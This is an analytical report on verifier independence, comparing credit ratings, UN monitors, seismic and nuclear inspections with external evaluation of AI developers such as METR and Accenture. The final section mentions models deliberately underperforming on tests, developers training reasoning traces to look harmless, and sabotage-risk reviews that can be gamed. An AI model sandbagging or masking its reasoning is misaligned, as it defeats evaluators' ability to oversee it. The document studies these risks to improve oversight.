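### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings offer a way to isolate the effect of who pays the verifier. An agency rates how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and investors use the rating to decide whether to buy them. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched, in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*

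When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This suggests that charging issuers caused the rise, since a general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

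The comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, too generous when issuers paid, or both. In a related study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charges issuers and one that charges investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

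Having the audience pay does not fully solve the problem, since investors have interests too. An investor who already owns a bond wants it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that investor-paid ratings can favour the paying client's position, though less so when the company's investors are sophisticated enough to scrutinise the ratings. A rival developer that paid for an AI evaluation might likewise want its competitor to fail, and other audiences would have to allow for that.

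### Why a certifier may reveal very little

An honest verifier may earn more by telling the audience almost nothing. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studies a certifier that learns what sellers know about their goods and then chooses how much to tell buyers. He shows that, in certain markets, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

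Suppose, for example, that the value of sellers' goods to buyers is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each seller knows the value of its own. If the certifier publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is 2.5. Sellers with goods worth more than 5 pay the fee, and buyers offer 2.5 for uncertified goods because that is their average value. The certifier earns an average of 1.25 per seller in the market.

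Now suppose the certifier announces only that a seller has a certificate, and buyers assume that any good without one is worthless. A certified good sells for 5, the average value of all goods. The certifier can charge just under 5, and every seller will pay because uncertified goods sell for nothing. The certifier's income is almost four times as high, and buyers learn nothing. If some goods were harmful, the certifier would also have to screen those out, or buyers might not want certified goods.

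The certifier profits because the audience suspects anyone who refuses certification. Hyde found a similar suspicion of governments that hold elections without observers. Once an audience treats refusal as a sign of guilt, hosts will pay for a certificate even if it provides almost no information.

Some real certifiers behave this way. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers that award pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. It also compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label for large appliances gives their expected energy use and running cost.

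Lizzeri's result is more worrying for promises, which people can decide to break, than for goods of fixed quality. If every host that pays gets a certificate, the certificate gives none of them a reason to behave well. *Opacity and Honest Certification*, a 2013 working paper on bribery of certifiers, makes the related point that a certifier has to reveal information when quality depends on the producer's effort. It adds that revealing nothing has one odd advantage, since no producer then has a reason to bribe the certifier.

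Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the model, buyers know how each certifier decides what to reveal, so a more informative certifier can attract sellers with good products. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but the old system still produced false reports because a careful auditor's report looked much like an invented one and plants could shop for the cheapest favourable result. More AI evaluators will therefore help only if audiences can tell the strict ones from the lenient ones.

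### What AI evaluators depend on

METR is the clearest example of an AI evaluator that accepts no payment from the companies it assesses for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use. Its money comes from other sources, and according to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

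With that money, METR could survive a quarrel with a developer, but it could not buy access to unreleased models, since only Anthropic, for example, can grant access to Anthropic's. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this access, along with free computing, gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. In the numerical example, a verifier that declines the fee would lose less than 100 by issuing an honest adverse report, but it would still lose something.

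Personal ties are another source of doubt. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. It says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

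Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to an ordinary audit contract. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first *embedded evaluator*, an outside evaluator that works inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and justifies this by the urgency of the task, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

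Accenture probably has an interest in Anthropic's success beyond the fee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business group since December 2025 to get more businesses using Anthropic's tools. An adverse report that frightened those businesses could cost Accenture sales as well as an evaluation contract. But Accenture also advises many clients who would be angry to learn that it had cleared an unsafe product. Whether that deters leniency depends on how likely they are to find out.

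ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic's deal with Accenture is not exclusive and that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. That could provide something like Gujarat's back-checks if two evaluators independently examined the same question, but not if each covered a different topic.

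### The open letter and the replies

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories set three minimum conditions, which AFP quotes. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, it should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

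Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, unless the joint group is considered insignificant. METR does much better, although a sceptic could call its continued access to models a reward if the developer would withdraw that access after a bad report.

The conditions are a minimum, and they leave a large gap because a developer could still choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee regardless of the findings. The evaluator would know that the developer decides whether to renew the contract. A ban on rewards for favourable findings ought to cover a renewal given for that reason, but it would be very hard to prove why a company had changed evaluators. In Gujarat, the researchers dealt with this by taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

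The developers have said more about funding and disclosure than about their other business with evaluators. When NPR asked about the partnership, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention the potential conflict. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, OpenAI thinks developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest and agree on scope and access before testing begins. Disclosure helps an audience decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't change the evaluator's incentives.

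### A standard for disclosing the terms

Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" for evaluations. Under the standard, evaluators publicly answer questions about the conditions of an evaluation and about conflicts of interest. The chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that transparency in the field is currently quite poor.

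SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, made such a disclosure about its work on OpenAI's Astra model. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio got four. SecureBio had also reduced the scope of its assessment.

Without the disclosure that SecureBio had four days to test the model before release, a reader might have assumed a much higher detection rate than that time could support. The disclosure also makes evaluators easier to compare, which is necessary for competition to reward strict ones. However, AEF-1 binds the evaluators that adopt it, while the developer still decides how many days to offer. An evaluator that insisted on 20 days might lose the work to a less demanding one, just as lenient election monitors can replace strict ones that decline an invitation.

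Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that correcting this would take legal mandates. He wants the law to require evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

### What the law changes

A law can require a check without changing who picks the checker. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and does not require a check, and it lets each company choose its own auditor or evaluator. According to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, it has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNBC notes that the companies and the government have yet to settle who will pay the evaluators or how the evaluators will report. A company could therefore meet its commitment by hiring a lenient evaluator, and its claim to have an independent auditor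 could become as uninformative as the certificates Lizzeri describes.

The European Union goes a little further on access. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of companies' evaluation procedures. The Act's code of practice does expect developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. The Act recommends outside evaluation, according to NPR, and the developer still chooses the evaluator. The evaluator gets free access but still has to pay its staff. Developers that follow the code report on their models to a public authority, the EU's AI Office.

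Illinois used to recommend outside checks, but its law SB 315, which Anthropic supported, requires annual independent audits from 2028. When every developer must be audited, an audience can no longer infer anything from a developer's willingness to accept an audit. What the audience can learn then depends on the quality of the audit, which depends on who appoints the auditor. If the developer appoints and pays the auditor, the arrangement has the same weakness as Gujarat's old rules, which also made audits compulsory.

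California has focused on who may act as a verifier. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both. The idea for these organisations comes from Fathom, a policy nonprofit. In its model, the government licenses competing private bodies to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

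Licensing alone may not prevent this. Auditors in Gujarat needed certificates and qualified staff, and could lose their certification for false reports, but they still wrote what their clients wanted. A licence matters if the state is likely to catch a dishonest verifier and revoke the licence. A registry makes it easier to trace complaints to an auditor, but if developers choose and pay auditors from the list, the auditors will still compete to please them. If reports go only to the developer, the state will also struggle to identify which auditors to remove.

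The same questions apply to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by two members of Congress in July 2026 that relies heavily on licensed verifiers. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the bill would create a market for verification outside the AI companies and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers to it. More verifiers would be welcome, but Gujarat already had a market for verification outside the plants, and the problem there was that the plants were the customers.

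Two other proposals come closer to the Gujarat reforms. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* suggests that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which resembles the central pool. To break the link between developers and evaluators completely, the fund or a regulator would also need to choose the evaluators. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes compulsory testing by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Inspection could work like a back-check if officials repeated some of the tests instead of only reviewing paperwork. Amodei would also let the government block a model that poses unacceptable risks, so an adverse report would have consequences beyond bad publicity.

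Random assignment would be harder to copy. Freedman puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. An evaluator drawn at random might know nothing about the risk in question, and the people who do know have often worked with AI companies. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone can be relied on for the necessary expertise, capacity and speed, which is partly why they favour private auditors. A regulator could still pick from a short list of qualified evaluators for each job and pay another evaluator to repeat a sample of the work. The developer would keep its say over secrecy and security, but it could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with the next contract.

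## Monitors that only one side of an international dispute accepted

A regulator can impose an auditor on a company, but nobody has that power over states in a dispute. Each state decides whether to let monitors in, and neither has to believe monitors that the other has accepted. The table compares five cases.

| Monitors | Who refused or doubted them | What they could see | What the doubting side concluded | How it ended |
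| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Emergency Force, 1956–67 | Israel | The armistice line, from the Egyptian side | Egypt could prepare for war behind the force, then dismiss it | Egypt ended its consent, and war followed within weeks |
| UN observers in Kashmir, since 1949 | India, since 1972 | The ceasefire line, with restrictions on the Indian side | The observers' mandate has lapsed | They are still there |
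| American seismologists in Kazakhstan, from 1986 | The US government | Ground motion near a Soviet nuclear test site | Seismic data could not verify limits on testing | A larger network with US government participation |
| Nuclear inspectors in South Africa, 1991–93 | Governments that suspected hidden bomb material | Plants, production records, staff and stored uranium | South Africa had probably declared everything | Routine inspections |
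| Weapons inspectors in Iraq, 2002–03 | The United States | Hundreds of sites, incomplete records, wary staff | Iraq was hiding weapons | The inspectors left and the United States invaded |

Cases chosen for their contrasts can show how one-sided monitoring works or fails, but not how often it does either. Estimating those rates requires data more like Fortna's on civil wars.

### A force on one side of the line

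In 1956 Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt. The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) to supervise the ceasefire, and in 1957 also assigned it to stand between the Egyptian and Israeli armies. The Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, wanted units on both sides of the armistice line, but while Egypt agreed to host them, Israel refused.

In November 1956, Israel's representative had warned the Assembly that if the force had to leave whenever Egypt asked, Egypt could build up its army behind the force and dismiss it when ready. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967), by Hammarskjöld's successor U Thant, quotes this warning and describes how Hammarskjöld tried to address it. He asked Egypt to acknowledge that it would not withdraw its consent before the force had finished its task. Egypt refused, and he and Egypt settled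 on a statement that Egypt would be guided by "good faith".

How far the 1956 statement bound Egypt was later disputed. In a private memorandum, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957), Hammarskjöld wrote that Egypt had the right to end its consent and that the only problem was whether that right should and could be limited. U Thant answered that neither Egypt nor the Assembly had ever seen the memorandum. He added that the "task" in the statement was to supervise the end of the fighting, which the force had done long before 1967.

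The force was also small. By 1967 it had about 3,400 men, 1,800 of them available to police 295 miles of line. They carried light weapons and had no authority over Egyptian troops. The buffer zone existed because the Egyptian army had agreed to stay out of it, which it did for more than ten years.

On the evening of 16 May 1967, an Egyptian officer handed the UN commander a letter asking him to remove his men from the border. Egyptian soldiers occupied a UN observation post the next day. The formal request reached U Thant at noon on 18 May, New York time, and he agreed to it that evening. On 22 May President Nasser announced a blockade of Israeli shipping in the Strait of Tiran, where the UN had kept 32 men. Most of the UN troops were still in their camps waiting to go home when Israel attacked on 5 June, and fifteen of them died.

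Egypt had said that its army was getting ready in case Israel attacked an Arab country. On 17 May U Thant told Egypt that UN observers had seen no recent troop movements that should cause undue concern along any of the lines. An impartial verifier had come close to clearing Israel, but Egypt still ended its consent a day later.

Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, strongly criticised the withdrawal of the UN force. In the news agency JTA's *U.N. Secretary General Takes Issue with Eban on Withdrawal of U.N.E.F*, U Thant replies that it would have helped considerably if Israel had ever accepted the force on its own side. He had raised the idea again on 18 May, and Israel's representative had called it entirely unacceptable. In the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General*, written shortly before the war, Thant argues that if the force had been on both sides, it would not necessarily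 have stopped being a buffer when the arrangement with Egypt lapsed.

U Thant was defending his own decision, but his argument is reasonable, if limited. UN troops on Israeli soil could have stayed without Egypt's permission. They would have needed Israel's, though, and an Israeli government planning to attack could have withdrawn it, as Egypt did.

### Observers in Kashmir

A party can also stop cooperating with monitors without sending them away. UN military observers have watched the ceasefire line between India and Pakistan in Kashmir since 1949. In 1972, after the previous year's war, the two countries agreed on a new Line of Control and agreed to settle their disputes between themselves. India has treated the observers' mandate as lapsed ever since. The UN holds that only the Security Council can end the mission.

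India still hosts the observers but restricts their work and no longer brings complaints to them, while Pakistan does. The observers therefore hear about many more alleged Indian breaches than Pakistani ones, and the number of complaints reflects who uses the observers more than who breaks the ceasefire.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly arguing that a ban would be impossible to verify, according to the press report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* (Papers Past). On 28 May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The project was meant to show that verification was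 no obstacle to a test ban, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

The verifier was thus American, though its own government had not chosen it, and it wanted the ban its findings were meant to support. This is more reason to discount its opinions than its seismograms, which other seismologists could analyse.

The Soviet government made a real concession by agreeing. In *An appreciation*, a memoir of the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who signed for the Academy, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall strong opposition in the Politburo to opening the area unless the Americans made a matching concession. The Soviet leadership endorsed the agreement on 9 July in its decision *On building seismic stations* (1986). The American team established its first station the same day, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

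Washington neither joined the project nor blocked it. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how the NRDC chairman's connections in the administration helped speed up the export permits for the seismometers. But the administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites unless they also watched an American test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the measuring device it preferred. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported another explanation, that the visitors did not represent the Soviet government. The seismologists got to Nevada two years later.

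### What the stations showed about detection

The project proved that the Soviet Union would let foreigners operate instruments near its test site, which it had long resisted. It provided less evidence that the stations could detect a secret test. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* quotes the seismologist Jonathan Berger as very pleased with the data, but the Soviet Union was observing a testing moratorium at the time. If a station recorded no nuclear explosions during the moratorium, that would not show how well it could detect them. NRDC's statement that its stations would detect explosions of a few tons was a forecast for borehole instruments it had not yet installed.

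The scientists later set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the rock carried seismic waves. The measurements mattered because the two governments were already arguing about the size of Soviet tests. A 1974 treaty, which both observed but neither had ratified, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

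*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces these accusations to a calibration error. American analysts estimated yields with a formula derived mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock in the upper mantle weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet sites carries waves better, so the formula made explosions there look larger than they were. A 1965 US test in Alaska had shown how large the error could be, when the formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction, but recommended about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

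That choice raised the false-alarm rate. Officials said American methods had a factor-of-two uncertainty, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. With the right correction, a legal test of 120 kilotons would appear to break the limit about 26% of the time. With a correction so small that it left estimates 50% too high, the same test would appear illegal about 70% of the time.

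Officials also misread the measurement uncertainty as room to cheat. They told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, but a country that cheated could not control whether the error made its test look smaller or larger. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and an equal chance of measuring above 600.

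Stations inside the country would have reduced the error, because they can pick up several kinds of wave with independent random errors. Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Van der Vink and Paine also compared the published yields of four Soviet explosions with readings from Norway. All four agreed to within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy the administration claimed for CORRTEX, but four explosions are a small sample.

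CORRTEX uses a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb, so it works only when the host announces the test and lets the inspectors drill. In 1988 the United States demonstrated it to Soviet scientists in Nevada. CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismometers measured it at 140. The State Department said the test was within the limit.

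### What changed in Washington

The project's best-documented effect was on Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC reported that several key moderates saw the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. Negotiators for the House and Senate then dropped the measure, and Congress did not impose a moratorium until six years later.

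The administration was harder to persuade. In 1987 members of Congress proposed twelve government-run stations in the Soviet Union, which seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for lacking data from Soviet territory. In June 1988 it told a House committee that such stations would serve no practical purpose and that there was too little data to support the claimed accuracy of seismic estimates. By then an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey, a government agency, had agreed with the Soviet Academy to build a joint network. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty in 1990, after the two governments negotiated new verification rules.

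Von Hippel and colleagues say that the project had a dramatic impact in the House. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, credits it with helping to restart stalled negotiations. Both claims need some caution. Von Hippel and his co-authors took part in the events, and Paine worked on the House measure as a congressional aide before he joined NRDC and wrote about the dispute. The Cold War also ended between the first seismogram and the 1992 moratorium, and it would be hard to separate the project's influence from the effects of that change.

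Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration objected to a test ban itself and used verification as a pretext. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed CORRTEX's limitations because time spent on it would help to hold off a ban. The administration's rejection of the stations is stronger evidence, since a government troubled by missing data had little reason to refuse a way to get it. An audience that doesn't want a promise to be verifiable can always find fault with a verifier. One way to recognise such an audience is to ask what evidence would satisfy it and see how it responds when offered that evidence.

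### Showing that nothing is missing

An inspector can check whether everything on a host's list is where the host says it is, but it is much harder to establish whether the list leaves anything out. The difficulty of showing that nothing relevant was kept from the verifier is called the *completeness problem*, and it also affects audits of AI developers.

The detection rate can't exceed the chance that the evidence is somewhere the inspectors will look. Suppose that chance is 60% if a host is cheating. Even inspectors who never overlook anything then have a detection rate, p, of only 0.6. If they raise no false alarms, a clean report increases an audience's confidence that the host is complying from 50% to 71%. Searching the same places again would add nothing, but extending the search to cover 90% of the possible hiding places would increase that confidence to 91%.

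Von Hippel and colleagues report that when Congress ordered the US Department of Energy to study how the United States and the Soviet Union might verify the destruction of warheads, the department questioned the value of doing so because nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had. Verifying that a thousand warheads were dismantled gives little reassurance if there may be thousands more in storage. Estimating how much bomb material a country has ever made would partly address this problem. Neutrons in a reactor alter trace elements in its graphite, so a graphite sample can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor produced. An American laboratory found the method accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it.

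### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and secretly took them apart after F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. In 1991 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). De Klerk disclosed the bombs only in March 1993. Until then, IAEA inspectors had been checking South Africa's uranium without official confirmation that some of it had been in weapons.

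The inspectors relied mainly on accounting. They used years of operating records from the uranium enrichment plant to estimate how much enriched uranium it should have produced, and compared this with what was in storage and in waste. After the disclosure, they also visited former weapons buildings, interviewed staff and watched the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert being made unusable. The agency reported finding no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

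This fell short of proof. If a plant has made 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and its accounts are accurate to within 5%, the error could be as large as 50 kilograms, enough for at least one bomb. South Africa had also destroyed many documents about the weapons. Other governments still largely accepted the result.

Iraq had a much worse record with inspectors. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but for years it hid a biological weapons programme from the inspectors. The inspectors left in 1998. In November 2002 the Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to demand that Iraq readmit inspectors and to give it a final chance to comply.

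The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq in under four months and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, said that important questions remained open and would take months to answer. American officials treated the open questions as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded later that month. An American-led survey later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

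South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons without inspectors present. South Africa's account was easier to verify, partly because it kept the uranium from its dismantled bombs, which inspectors could measure against the production records. Iraq destroyed chemical and biological weapons in secret and kept poor records. Without a reliable record, an inspector cannot easily tell whether a missing shipment of nerve agent was destroyed or hidden.

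Interviews helped in South Africa because the government wanted its staff to talk and they had little to fear if they did. Many Iraqi scientists would not meet inspectors without an official or a tape recorder in the room. Inspectors could not tell whether the scientists were protecting a secret weapons programme or were afraid of what Saddam Hussein's government would do to anyone it suspected of disloyalty.

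The change of policy probably mattered most, because it gave people a reason to believe South Africa before the inspectors reported. De Klerk was dismantling apartheid, the wars on the country's borders had wound down, and his government had little use for the bomb. Iraq still had the ruler who had deceived earlier inspectors. If an audience begins 80% confident in South Africa and 10% confident in Iraq, a clean report with a p of 0.6 about each raises its confidence to 91% for South Africa but only 22% for Iraq.

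This makes American doubt in late 2002 understandable, but by March 2003 the inspectors had followed up American claims and tips as well as searching places they chose themselves. The IAEA found that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that aluminium tubes the United States had linked to enrichment were probably for rockets. When inspectors check the doubters' own leads and find nothing, it is harder for the doubters to say that they looked in the wrong places. Each failed lead should have reduced the US government's confidence in its claims. By voting for the inspections, it had accepted the inspectors but had not committed itself to accepting their findings.

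### When a party can end the check

The monitored state can end the monitoring, as Egypt did. So can the side that doubts that state, as in Iraq, where the inspectors left because an attack was coming. The states that supply a mission can also end it. After Egypt asked UNEF to leave in 1967, two governments with troops in the force quickly said they would withdraw them, which by itself would have begun to break up the force.

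An audience can treat a host's withdrawal of consent as an adverse report, but one whose false-alarm rate is uncertain. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hosts mean to keep their promises and the other 100 are about to break theirs openly. In a given year, 5% of the sincere hosts end their consent for innocent reasons, such as public resentment of foreign troops, and 60% of the others end theirs. Then 45 of the 105 hosts that withdraw are sincere, so a withdrawal should lower the audience's confidence in a host from 90% to 43%. The absence of a withdrawal is much less reassuring about hidden breaches, because a host that plans to cheat in secret would rather keep a verifier that is unlikely to catch it. Withdrawal also leaves the host's motives unclear. In May 1967, Israel could see that Egypt was ready for a confrontation, but not whether it meant to attack or only to deter an attack.

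Israel had 20 days between the first Egyptian letter and the war, but UNEF stopped working as a buffer within about two days. Its departure was meant to take weeks, and according to the United Nations report the first troops left only on 29 May, but by then they had nothing useful to do. A notice period is therefore valuable only if the verifier can keep working during it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which helps if other countries can respond in that time and the departing state has not already made most of its preparations.

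Procedure alone will not deter a government from withdrawing its consent to a monitor. In 1957 Israel took comfort from an assurance that any proposal to remove UNEF from the Gulf of Aqaba would first go to an advisory committee, which could ask for a meeting of the General Assembly. When Egypt requested the force's withdrawal in 1967, U Thant consulted the committee within hours, and none of its members proposed calling the Assembly.

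A host gives more assurance if it stands to lose something by leaving. Under the American–Soviet seismic programme, a similar number of stations in each country sent data to the other, so a government that shut down its own stations risked losing the other side's data. A host could also agree in advance to a penalty, say a loss of 12, for ending its consent. A sincere host with a 5% chance of an innocent reason to leave expects to lose 0.6, which would reduce its payoff in the earlier worked example from 7 to 6.4. A host that already plans to leave expects to lose all 12. Agreeing to the penalty is therefore evidence of sincerity from the first day, though a host may refuse it for reasons other than bad faith. Egypt would not promise to keep UNEF until its task was done, but it was negotiating while three foreign armies were on its territory and had good reason to guard its right to send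 foreign soldiers home.

U Thant also objected that it was illogical to penalise Egypt for having cooperated with the force for ten years when Israel had never admitted it. If only withdrawing consent carries a penalty, a government can avoid it by never letting the monitors in, so refusing them has to carry a penalty too.

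## What a verifier can establish at each level of access to an AI developer

In South Africa, nuclear inspectors could compare stored uranium with years of production records. People who test AI models often have only a few days and can do little more than send the model questions and read its answers. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points this out and distinguishes three kinds of access: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has. An evaluator may have a lot of one kind and very little of another, and the combination determines which commitments it can check.

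### From the public interface to the training data

Anyone who can use a product can check a promise that it will refuse certain requests. One harmful answer proves a breach, but a thousand refusals are much weaker evidence that the promise holds, because a cleverer request might have worked. Testing through the public interface also can't settle whether the underlying model lacks a dangerous ability, since the safeguards may be hiding it. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits can leave an evaluator with too few answers for a statistically sound result. This testing also happens after the developer has released the model, so any harm may have already started.

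Some developers give evaluators a version of the model without its safeguards. This lets a verifier check the "if" half of an if-then commitment, which is whether the model has the capability that is supposed to trigger extra protection. The verifier can also measure how much protection the safeguards add by testing the model with and without them. It cannot learn from either version whether the developer has kept a promise to protect the weights from theft.

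Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide these traces from users. A verifier that can read them has a better chance of telling whether a model that failed a task was incapable, refused, or deliberately underperformed. This makes the traces useful for checking a promise to report test scores accurately. To check a promise not to train the model to make its reasoning look harmless, the verifier would need the training records instead, because a developer that broke this promise successfully would have harmless-looking traces.

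An evaluator with *black-box* access can only send inputs and read outputs. With *grey-box* access, it can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, it can examine everything, including the weights, and retrain the model. The EU's code of practice asks developers for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for significant jumps in capability, and white-box for step changes or when the decision to release depends on the result.

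A verifier with access to training data can check whether a developer kept a promise to leave out certain material, such as papers on dangerous viruses. The data also helps the verifier interpret test results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a graphics language meant for technical diagrams. People had posted many animal drawings in that language online, and GPT-4 may have seen them in training, which would make the unicorn less impressive as a sign of reasoning. Even with complete access to one model and its data, a verifier cannot tell whether the developer kept a promise not to train a different model.

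Developers have reasons to refuse access this deep. An outsider can sometimes work out a model's size from its next-word probabilities alone, and evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, reading rooms and escorts.

### Documents, interviews and continuous presence

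A verifier can check a promise about procedure, such as a promise that a named executive will approve every release, only from inside the company. With internal documents, it can compare the approval and release dates, and staff can tell it whether people follow the written procedure. The verifier still cannot check a promise never to train a certain kind of system, because a company that had broken the promise would leave the evidence out of the documents it handed over.

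METR had this sort of access in 2025, when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR saw the unredacted report, asked Anthropic for assurances about the models the report covered, and followed up in writing and in interviews with employees. One of its questions helped Anthropic notice a miscommunication among its own staff about whether its training methods might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. But METR had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it said its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

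A verifier that stays at the company can watch decisions as they are made. It can check a promised three-month pause in a training run, which nobody could do in a single visit. METR's staff at Anthropic now have a version of this access. The verifier will still struggle to check a promise that covers computers it doesn't know about, and it cannot check anything after it leaves.

### Ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

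Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) could use the model through an interface for ten business days, half the time the AEF-1 standard suggests an independent evaluation often needs. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public AI research competition.

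METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not tried to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

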